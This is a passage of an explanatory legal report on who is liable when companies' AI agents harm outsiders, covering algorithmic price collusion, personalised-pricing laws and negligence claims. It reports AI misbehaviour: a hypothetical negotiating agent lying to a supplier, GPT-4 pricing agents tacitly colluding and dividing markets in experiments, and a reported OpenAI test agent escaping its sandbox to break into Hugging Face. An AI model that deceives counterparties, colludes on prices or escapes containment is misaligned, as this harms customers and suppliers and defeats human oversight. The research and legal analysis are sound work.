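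Some suppliers have stronger protection. France caps most payment periods at 60 days from the invoice and can fine a company up to €2 million for exceeding the limit. In the food trade, EU law requires larger buyers to pay smaller suppliers within 60 days, or 30 for perishable goods. These rules apply whether a human or a program did the bargaining. American law generally lets private companies set payment terms by contract.

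The law of misrepresentation is more promising if the agent lied, for example by telling the lamp maker that a competitor had already accepted 90 days at the same price when no such competitor existed. In England, someone led into a contract by a false statement of fact may be able to cancel it. They can also claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 unless the other side proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The lamp maker would not have to show that anyone at Halden knew the statement was false, which avoids the difficulty in *Quoine*. Halden would have to prove its grounds, and it would have none if the model had made the competitor up.

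She would still have to prove what the agent said, that it was untrue and that it influenced her. Proving what it said is easy if she kept the chat. Proving it was untrue may require Halden's records, since only Halden knows what its other suppliers agreed to. Halden's contract might also say that neither side relied on anything outside the written terms, although English courts can disregard an unreasonable clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation.

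Courts set aside contracts for economic duress only when the pressure was illegitimate, and hard bargaining by a large customer is usually legitimate. If the agent says that Halden will not renew unless she accepts 75 days, it is threatening something that Halden is normally free to do.

### Shops that never agreed to deal

Some businesses end up dealing with another company's agent without any negotiation. In April 2025, Amazon began testing "Buy for Me", which lets shoppers in its app order goods that Amazon does not sell. An AI agent goes to the seller's website and fills in the order with the customer's details.

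In January 2026, CNBC and other outlets reported complaints from independent shops that Amazon had listed their goods without asking. Some learned of it only when orders arrived from unfamiliar email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Angie Chua, who runs a stationery business in California, had chosen not to sell on Amazon. Other owners said the listings included out-of-stock goods. Amazon replied that it used public information from the shops' websites, that the programme helped shops find customers, and that any shop could leave by sending an email.

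The rules on attribution only partly help these shops. The order counts as the customer's, so a shop that accepts it has a contract with the customer. If Amazon's listing describes a lamp that the shop no longer makes, the shop has not promised anyone that lamp, because it never authorised Amazon to speak for it. But the shop may still have to deal with an angry customer and a refund.

It is less certain whether a shop can stop the listings if Amazon refuses. It might rely on trademark or false-advertising law if shoppers wrongly believe that it has partnered with Amazon, or on copyright law if Amazon copied its photographs. It could also ban automated purchases in its website's terms, though courts do not always enforce terms that a visitor never clicked to accept. Amazon itself sued Perplexity in November 2025 for letting an AI browser shop in customers' Amazon accounts. For Chua and the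 other owners, using Amazon's opt-out was cheaper than suing, but a shop has to discover the listing before it can opt out.

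## Who answers when a pricing system makes outsiders pay more?

Often nobody does, because companies in the United States and Europe are generally free to set their own prices, whether a manager or a program chooses them. Several American states have begun to restrict the use of personal data in pricing, and their laws cover systems that a company builds for itself. Competition law applies when competitors agree on prices. But if, without any agreement, Halden's pricing agent and a rival's each learn not to undercut the other, the customers of both companies pay more and probably have no claim against either.

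### Three ways for software to raise a price

Demand-based pricing raises a price when many people want something or little of it is left. Everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. Halden might charge more for garden chairs on the first hot weekend in May and less in October, so people who cannot wait would pay more.

Personalised pricing shows different people different prices at the same moment. The software uses data about each shopper to estimate the most she will pay. The people who pay more are not always rich. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

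Coordinated pricing makes competitors' prices rise together. It can happen because companies share software or data, or because each company's own software learns that price cuts reduce profit. Suppose Halden and a rival both sell a lamp for €50. Halden could win customers by charging €47, but if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, Halden wins almost none and earns €3 less on every lamp. Software that learns this will stop cutting prices. It may then try €52 and keep that price if the rival follows.

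Customers of both companies then pay more. Customers of a third shop may also pay more if its owner sees two competitors charging €52 and raises her own price from €48 to €50. She needs no software to do this, and her customers have never dealt with Halden.

### Forty cents from a million people

Suppose Halden's agent adds €0.40 to the price of a pack of candles, and a million customers buy one pack each. Halden collects an extra €400,000. If a rival follows by raising its price €0.30, its 500,000 customers pay another €150,000, none of which goes to Halden.

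No customer has lost more than 40 cents, so none can show the significant effect that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions requires. Neither the EU AI Act's high-risk categories for insurance and credit nor Colorado's law covers candle prices.

A competition authority can consider the whole €550,000, because its job is to protect the market. But a large total does not prove that anyone broke the law, since shops have always raised prices when they thought customers would pay. The authority also needs evidence of unlawful conduct, such as an agreement between Halden and the rival.

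### What happened at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report price changes to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) examines the German petrol market after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

No list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often and respond faster to rivals. But a station might have adopted the software because its business was already changing. To separate the software's effect from the effect of those changes, they used how widely each brand's stations had adopted it, which depends more on headquarters than on conditions at one station.

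Margins rose by about 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If a station had a margin of 8 cents a litre before, a 28% increase would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, though they should have if the software had only helped owners judge demand better. At other stations, the increase took about a year to appear, which would fit software that gradually learned not to compete hard. Assad and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Its main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, so they could not see how any station's program worked or whether two rivals had the same supplier.

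### Agents that keep prices high without instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two agents built on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. The researchers instructed both agents to maximise long-run profit. After each round, each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a machine.

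In the standard version of this market, each item costs 1 to make. Two firms competing normally would each charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. At the higher price, buyers pay 31% more per item and the firms earn about 50% more.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither set mentioned collusion, so a lawyer checking the first would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

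The agents kept written plans, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with one of the warnings. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices over several rounds, which is how economists expect companies to discourage undercutting when they cannot sign a contract.

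The original experiment used a model that is now very old, but an August 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with the much newer GPT-5.2. It is harder to know whether the pattern would hold in a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies test nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets, and that companies began using language models for pricing too recently for there to be much public data. Fish and colleagues did find high prices between agents of different kinds, but a furniture retailer has thousands of products and many competitors.

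Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. An authority that looked only for identical prices would miss this.

### Landlords with the same software

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's case against RealPage, which sells American landlords software that recommends rents. Two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to each of them. The department also alleged that special rules in the software tended to push rents up, and that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices.

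In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in apartments where landlords used it, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the increase at about $25 a month. Both figures depend on models of what rents would have been without coordination, and the gap between them suggests how uncertain such estimates are.

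RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, and a judge approved the agreement in 2026, as WSOC-TV reported. Its main terms are these:

- When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data is at least twelve months old and does not come from active leases.
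- RealPage cannot stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own limits for accepting recommendations automatically.
- An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages under this agreement, according to Newsday. Some landlords have paid. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. LivCor agreed to pay the same amount, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Tenants have separately won settlements worth more than $141 million from landlords in a class action.

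### Buying the same program is not an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It does not prohibit companies from watching each other's prices and independently deciding to charge the same, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Price-fixing under EU law similarly requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of cooperation, and companies may adapt to what their competitors do.

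In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), hotel guests in Las Vegas sued Cendyn, a software company, and several casino hotels that used its pricing recommendations. The guests first argued that the hotels had conspired with one another through the software, but a district court found no sign of an agreement. On appeal, they argued instead that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade, because prices rose once competing hotels had all bought the software.

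The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, rejected this. The licences left each hotel free to ignore the recommended price, and the guests did not argue on appeal that the software passed confidential information between hotels. Competitors may therefore each buy the same program for their own reasons, even if prices rise afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes the ruling as the only federal appeal decision on the subject at the time, and notes that district courts had reached different results. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Law360.

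The confidential data is the main difference from RealPage. In Europe, what a company knew can also matter. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The European Court of Justice held that a court could presume that an agency that knew of the message had taken part, unless the agency publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities or showed in some other way that it had not.

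The same court held in *Kone* (2014) that cartel members may have to compensate people who bought from a company outside the cartel, if the cartel's high prices let that company charge more. American courts are divided on such claims. But *Kone* does not help customers if the companies never agreed on anything.

### Why Halden's own agent is the hardest case

Competition law is easy to apply to software that carries out a human agreement. In 2016 Britain's competition authority fined Trod, which sold posters on Amazon, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut it. Both companies used repricing software to keep to the agreement. The result would have been the same if they had built the software themselves.

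Halden's data team, by contrast, built the pricing agent alone, from Halden's own sales records. Suppose the agent also reads competitors' prices from their websites, as any shopper can, and nobody at Halden has discussed prices with a competitor. Halden then shares no pricing-software supplier with its competitors and has no access to their confidential data. It would already comply with the data rules in the RealPage settlement. Its customers would have to prove that Halden and its competitors had an agreement on prices, even though no person made one.

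Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning is a good reason for Halden to find out how its agent works, but understanding the agent would not make its conduct illegal. The team might find that the agent keeps lamps at €52 because the rival does too, which is a strategy a human manager could lawfully follow.

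Competition law has tolerated this partly because a judge can hardly order a manager to forget what a competitor charges, and partly because people found such a strategy hard to keep up, since somebody usually gave in and cut prices. Software weakens both reasons. A court could order a company to remove competitors' prices from the software's inputs, or to test the software against a copy of itself before using it. Software can also respond to every price cut within minutes. Checking its instructions would not be enough, because an innocent-looking sentence in them changed prices considerably in the experiment by Fish and colleagues.

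To enforce a ban on high prices reached in this way, an authority would have to work out what competitive prices would have been, because prices also rise together when wood or fuel becomes more expensive. It would also be hard to say which company had done wrong. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found in a theoretical study that simple algorithms can raise prices even when companies don't collude, because a slower company gains little by undercutting a rival that responds at once.

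Other parts of competition law are unlikely to help. EU law can prohibit a dominant company from charging unfair prices, but an ordinary furniture retailer is not dominant. American law allows even a monopolist to charge high prices if it gained its position lawfully.

### California's law on common algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more companies that relies on competitor data, including public data, to set or influence prices. A company breaks the law if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or if it pressures another company into adopting the recommended price.

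An algorithm that only Halden uses is not a "common pricing algorithm" under AB 325. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, confirms that companies with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". According to CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have banned any pricing algorithm that used competitors' nonpublic data, possibly including one built in-house.

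The definition is less clear for an agent that a company configures. If Halden and a competitor both built pricing agents on the same language model and gave each agent the other company's public prices, a customer could argue that the companies used a common method. The companies could answer that they had added different instructions and data. Even if the customer won that point, she would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion, which is why Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the new ban may add little to existing law.

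Another part of AB 325 could matter more to customers. Whenever they sue under California's main competition law, they now only have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. This makes it easier to reach the stage at which a company must hand over documents, and it applies to in-house systems too. Customers still have to prove the same things to win.

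### The Instacart tests

Evidence on personalised pricing is weaker, because an outsider normally sees only one price. To compare prices, three American groups tested the grocery delivery company Instacart by having 437 people in four cities add the same goods from the same store to their carts at the same time. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), almost three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers* reports that these items each had two to five prices and that the cost of a full cart varied by an average of 7%.

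The groups estimated that this could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. To lose that much from a 7% difference, a family would have to spend about $17,000 a year on groceries and always get the higher prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would pay more on some items and less on others.

The experiment shows that Instacart charged people different prices, but not that it used their personal data to do so. Instacart said the tests helped retailers keep prices affordable, according to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*. The company ended the tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the groups published their results. Publicity was enough to end them without a court order, but gathering the evidence took hundreds of volunteers comparing their screens at the same moment.

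### Do some buyers pay less?

Companies argue that flexible prices help customers who could not otherwise afford a product. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* gives the example of a coupon for someone who has not bought a product for months. If the coupon persuades her to buy, both she and the shop gain.

Suppose a table costs Halden €150, and three shoppers would pay at most €300, €260 and €200 for it. If Halden has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at €260, where it sells two tables and earns €220. With good data it could charge €290, €250 and €190 instead, sell three tables and earn €280. One shopper pays €30 more, another pays €10 less, and the third gets a table she would not have bought at €260. Two of the three are better off, but the shoppers' total gain, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, falls from €40 to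 €30.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) found much the same in a field experiment that tested prices for businesses signing up to a recruitment website. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices raised the company's expected profit by 19%. More than 60% of customers would have paid less, but customers as a group would have been worse off. Some buyers can therefore benefit, but only if the company doesn't know too much about them. With perfect information, Halden could charge each shopper the most she would pay, and none of them would gain anything.

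Demand-based pricing is easier to defend. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with pricing software cut rents more readily when demand was weak, which filled more apartments. Business groups told California's legislators that algorithms make prices more responsive to supply and demand. But a company can get this benefit without its competitors' confidential data, so the benefit does not justify coordination. At the German petrol stations, margins depended on whether the competitor also had the software, so better forecasts were not the whole explanation.

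### Laws on personal data in prices

Since November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has generally required companies that use an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set her price to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A retailers' association sued, arguing that the requirement violated free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The shopper learns from the notice that the company used her data, but not whether using it raised or lowered her price.

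Three more states passed laws in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares them.

| State | What the law does | Does it cover Halden's tables? | Who can enforce it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Requires a notice | Yes | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| Maryland | Bans using personal data to raise food prices at large food shops and delivery services | No | Attorney general | October 2026 |
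| Connecticut | Bans personalised prices in retail, except for discounts and some other cases | Yes | Attorney general | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Bans personalised prices for groceries, including cleaning and paper products | No, but it may cover other household goods | Attorney general and customers | August 2027 |

All four laws apply to the company that sets the price, so Halden would still be covered if it built the agent itself. But the exceptions for discounts could help companies avoid the laws. In Connecticut, Halden could make €265 the standard price of a table and offer one neighbour €25 off to win her back as a customer. It would have to post the discount and its terms prominently, so the other neighbour could at least find out about the lower price.

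Of the four, only New Jersey lets customers sue, and they can recover three times their loss. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate that loss. A customer might compare her price with the lowest price anyone paid, the average price, or the price the shop would have charged everyone without the data. If the lowest price were the baseline, almost every customer would count as having lost money, including those who paid less because of the system.

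More bans may follow. Seattle passed one in October 2026, and New York's city council approved another in November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. A New York state bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in mid-November. According to ICSC, a trade group for shopping centres, it would also require companies to disclose automated pricing that uses no personal data, such as Halden's pricing of garden chairs, and the kinds of information that influence the price. Colorado's governor vetoed a pricing bill in June.

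### Federal and EU measures

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which DLA Piper (2026) considers a source of uncertainty for the pricing laws. But in August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement linking some of these pricing practices to the existing federal ban on unfair or deceptive conduct. The House Oversight Committee (2026) welcomed the proposal and said its own inquiry had found that consumers often cannot tell whether a company used their data to set a price.

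In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target and Uber, to explain how they use personal data to set pay and prices. In 2024 it sent similar orders to eight companies that offered pricing tools and services. The newer orders could also reveal agents that companies built in-house, which the earlier orders could not.

General consumer law can also apply to a company's own software. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle claims by California prosecutors that it showed people lower prices in its car park than inside the shop, as Smalley recounts.

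Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online traders to tell consumers before they buy if a price has been personalised by automated means. The rule does not cover prices that change only with demand. Britain had left the EU by then and did not adopt the same requirement. The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may deal with personalised pricing more directly. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

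A shopper in the EU can use the GDPR to ask Halden for the data behind her price, including any profile it has made of her. The data could show that Halden has classed her as someone who rarely compares prices, but Halden does not have to tell her what it charged her neighbour.

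## Can an injured outsider find out, prove fault and recover damages?

An outsider has a fair chance of compensation if a company's AI agent injures her or damages her property, but a poor one if she loses only money or a job. Negligence, the general law on carelessness, does not depend on a sale, so it applies to in-house agents as well as licensed ones. But it rarely covers purely financial loss, and she has to prove carelessness largely from records the company holds. Some statutes make this easier, though each helps only certain people.

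### Learning that an agent acted

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see whether a reader could tell how people might stop, check or challenge what an agent does. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. All dated from 2020 or later, described a system that could do more than write text, and gave enough detail to assess at least two features. A coder recorded how clearly each document described each feature.

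| Feature | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent uses | 40 |
| Records or monitoring of its actions | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for a person to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo report that documents acknowledging effects on third parties rarely provided for notice, a reference number for the action or a way to object, though they did not count notices to third parties separately. If an agent cancels another passenger's ticket, for example, the airline may have a complete log while the passenger doesn't know which action to complain about. The only clear account of how to challenge an action came from a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, not from a description of a working agent.

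These figures describe documents, not companies' practices. The researchers chose documents for their technical detail and do not report that a second person checked the coding. A company may also have an unpublished complaints procedure, though an outsider can hardly use one she has not heard of.

Commercial products have similar gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and found no documented practice, for 21 of them, of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Suppliers of business platforms generally left this to their customers, so an agent that Halden built on such a platform might identify itself as AI only if Halden configured it to. The index covers agents as of the end of 2025, before the EU's duty to disclose AI took effect. It also excludes agents that companies use only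 internally, so it would not list Halden's pricing agent.

### Finding the company and its records

A business may not know who sent an agent to its website, whereas a rejected applicant knows that she applied to Halden. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, and only seven had stable, published details that a website could check.

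Suppose an unidentified agent places 400 false orders with the lamp maker. An English court can order a company innocently involved in the wrongdoing, such as a payment provider, to reveal who was responsible. In the United States, she may be able to sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the name from a third party. In either country, she pays a lawyer before she knows whether the defendant is worth suing.

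Next the applicant needs Halden's records. In English litigation, each side generally has to disclose documents that harm its own case, but usually only after the claim has begun. American courts also allow extensive disclosure, but a claimant must first allege enough facts to make her claim plausible, which is hard without the records. Courts in Germany and many other EU countries order much less disclosure. The applicant can also request her own data under the GDPR, which Halden must normally provide free of charge within a month, but the response would not include Halden's test results.

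Halden may not have kept the records. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which the Ministry of Justice supports, considered this problem in a July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement does not bind courts, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised on the new one.

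According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks that when a company's poor record-keeping leaves the facts uncertain, courts can draw inferences against the company or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. One precedent is *Keefe* (2010), where the Court of Appeal did not let a shipping company benefit from its failure to measure noise on its ships when it faced a claim over a crew member's hearing loss. Companies that use agents therefore have a reason to keep logs. But Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose private information without helping the people affected, who may be unable to see or understand them.

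### What counts as negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused her a foreseeable kind of loss. She must show that her account is more likely true than not.

The taskforce sees no reason why these rules cannot apply to AI. It thinks a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a tool built for one narrow purpose. The maker of a general-purpose model is much less likely to be liable, because such models have so many uses that it may be hard to show the maker should have foreseen a particular one. If Halden configures a model for hiring, an injured outsider should therefore usually claim against Halden first.

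A company's carelessness can be as ordinary as not testing its software. Suppose the software that prepares CVs for Halden's hiring agent sometimes drops the second page, and Halden would have noticed if it had tested the software on twenty real CVs. An applicant in Leeds comes thirty-first because the agent never received the page listing her eight years as a shop manager. She doesn't need to explain how a language model works to show that Halden should have tested its software.

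It is harder to show that a company should have foreseen something its agent worked out for itself. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an agent's independence can protect the people behind it from liability, because their general instructions may have little connection with the harmful act. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer that legally only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. They add that companies already have notice from published incidents that agents may exceed their instructions.

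*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), one of the cases cited, shows how this works. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion, and an eight-year-old boy suffered severe burns. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the boy won. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent negotiate should foresee that it may say something false, even if the company could not have predicted the particular lie. The argument is weaker when an agent causes a kind of harm nobody has seen before.

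In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly disclosed that an agent still in testing had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a direct human instruction (Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. The case may clarify what precautions a company must take before it releases an agent, although the claimant is the state and not Hugging Face.

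### When nobody at the company was careless

Under vicarious liability, employers are normally liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. If this rule covered software, an outsider would only have to show that the agent behaved badly.

The taskforce concluded that it does not. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so its owner has nothing to be vicariously liable for. Halden could still be vicariously liable for an engineer who carelessly skipped the tests. But if everyone at Halden acted reasonably and the agent still did something that would have been careless in a human, the outsider has no claim in negligence. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap" (Krook, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026).

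English law makes it easier for some people to recover damages. A hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass to anyone else, so it may have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. Employers owe their staff a similar duty. Halden probably owes no such duty to applicants, shoppers or suppliers.

Mihailis Diamantis, whom Gardhouse and colleagues cite, would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls it and benefits from it. Halden would then be liable for its bargaining agent as it is for a human buyer. But an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongs, so a court would still have to decide what counts as carelessness by software.

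Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because software has no intentions, the law should judge the companies behind it by objective standards. A company could then not lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts could look at the goals a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had.

A court will have difficulty deciding what to compare the software with. Suppose Halden's delivery robots have half as many accidents as human couriers, but one of them hits a pedestrian whom any human would have seen. She gets nothing if the court looks at the robots' overall record, but if it looks only at her accident, Halden has to pay for the mistake even though its robots are safer than human couriers.

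Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove fault. The law already applies this rule to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In 2020 the European Parliament called for it to apply to operators of high-risk AI, according to its *AI liability directive*. This would cover companies that run agents they never sell. The main objection is cost. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

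Other scholars doubt that AI needs special treatment. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence for makers of general-purpose models. For agents like Halden's, ordinary negligence seems able to handle many questions of fault, because dropping a page from a CV is careless on any theory. The applicant in Leeds has more trouble proving causation and loss.

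### Did the mistake change the result?

The usual test is whether she would have suffered the loss if Halden had taken care. An expert could restore the missing page and rerun the ranking, perhaps 100 times because the agent's answers may vary. If she reaches the top thirty in 62 of the runs, the missing page probably kept her out. The taskforce accepts that such simulations could help prove a case. But the expert needs the same version of the model, and the model maker may withdraw it before the case reaches court.

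When several parties each break a duty and contribute to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, English courts may accept proof that a party materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this approach could not apply to AI. The approach might not help the applicant much, because the model maker probably owes her no duty.

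The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild* (2002) and held employers liable for materially increasing the risk of an illness, because scientists could not show which employer had caused it. Courts have not extended that exception beyond personal injury.

### Losses that negligence leaves out

English law does not generally compensate people for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Halden could therefore win even if it admitted that it was careless and that the applicant missed out on an interview because of its mistake.

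The standard example is *Spartan Steel* (1973). A contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a factory, which ruined a batch of metal in the furnace and prevented the factory from processing four more. The owner recovered £368 for the metal's lost value and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It could not recover £1,767 for the other four, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. One reason for the rule is that a single mistake, such as a fault in a pricing agent, could cost an enormous number of people money.

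Courts make exceptions when one person takes responsibility for another's financial interests. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer could owe damages to a former employee for a careless reference. Halden, by contrast, has no earlier relationship with an applicant and assesses her for its own purposes.

German law also restricts claims for purely financial loss, while French law has no general rule against them. In the United States, the general duty of care in the third Restatement concerns physical harm, as Mukherjee and Chang note, and courts often reject claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

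Even where the law allows a claim, the applicant has lost only a chance of a job. English courts have been willing to value a lost chance since *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), in which an actress missed the final selection for a competition because the organiser had not given her proper notice. Fifty finalists were competing for twelve theatre engagements, and the jury awarded her £100 for breach of contract. The applicant's chance was smaller. If thirty people had an equal chance of one job, and the job would have paid her £9,000 more over the following year, her chance was worth £300. A court might also consider a one-in-thirty chance too speculative to compensate.

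The GDPR, and the British law based on it, may give her a better claim. Both require companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and a CV with a missing page is incomplete. A person who suffers damage because of a breach can claim compensation, including for distress, and the company has to prove it was not responsible.

The European Court of Justice explained what counts as damage in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies. A man who had not consented was offended by the party it assigned him, and claimed €1,000. The court held that a claimant must have suffered some damage beyond the breach itself, but that the damage does not have to be serious. The applicant would therefore not have to show physical injury, though she would still have to prove that the breach caused her loss or distress.

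### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* to make fault easier to prove. It would have applied to claims for damages that did not depend on a contract, against companies that used AI as well as those that supplied it.

As EU Law Analysis (2023) explains, courts could have ordered proportionate disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the relevant duty of care. If a claimant established the company's fault and showed that the AI's output caused her damage, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to that output. The company could have rebutted either presumption.

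The directive would have helped the applicant in thirty-first place the most, because hiring is a high-risk use. The shopper could not have demanded disclosure, because Halden's pricing agent is probably not high-risk. The directive also would not have changed which losses a country compensates, so a claimant whose national law did not cover purely financial loss would still have lost, even with better evidence.

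In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator, called this a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Members of another committee still voted to continue working on liability. But the Commission's Henna Virkkunen argued that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before rewriting its liability rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

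That could take a long time because the Act's main duties have been delayed. In December 2025 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). The Commission appears not to have proposed a replacement by early December 2026. Claims based on fault therefore depend on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The new product liability directive has similar rules on disclosure and presumptions, but they do not help someone who lost a job or was charged a high price.

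### Claims too small to bring alone

The shopper who overpaid for her table might sue in small-claims court, but the fee and a day off work could easily cost more than she would win. A joint claim by everyone who overpaid could justify hiring lawyers and experts.

Under an EU directive from 2020, approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers when a company breaks certain EU laws, including the GDPR and the rules on telling shoppers about personalised prices. Each country decides whether consumers have to join the action or are included unless they leave. That choice is decisive when losses are very small, because hardly anyone will fill in a form to recover 40 cents. The directive does not cover claims by businesses such as the lamp maker, or claims under competition law.

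English law makes collective claims over data difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, and suggested damages of £750 each. The Supreme Court held that the case could not go ahead in that form because each user had to show damage individually.

Competition claims have a better procedure, which includes everyone in the affected group by default. Walter Merricks used it to sue Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people who had allegedly paid higher prices because shops passed on its card fees. Many had never dealt with Mastercard. The claim was originally worth up to £14 billion, and Merricks settled it for £200 million.

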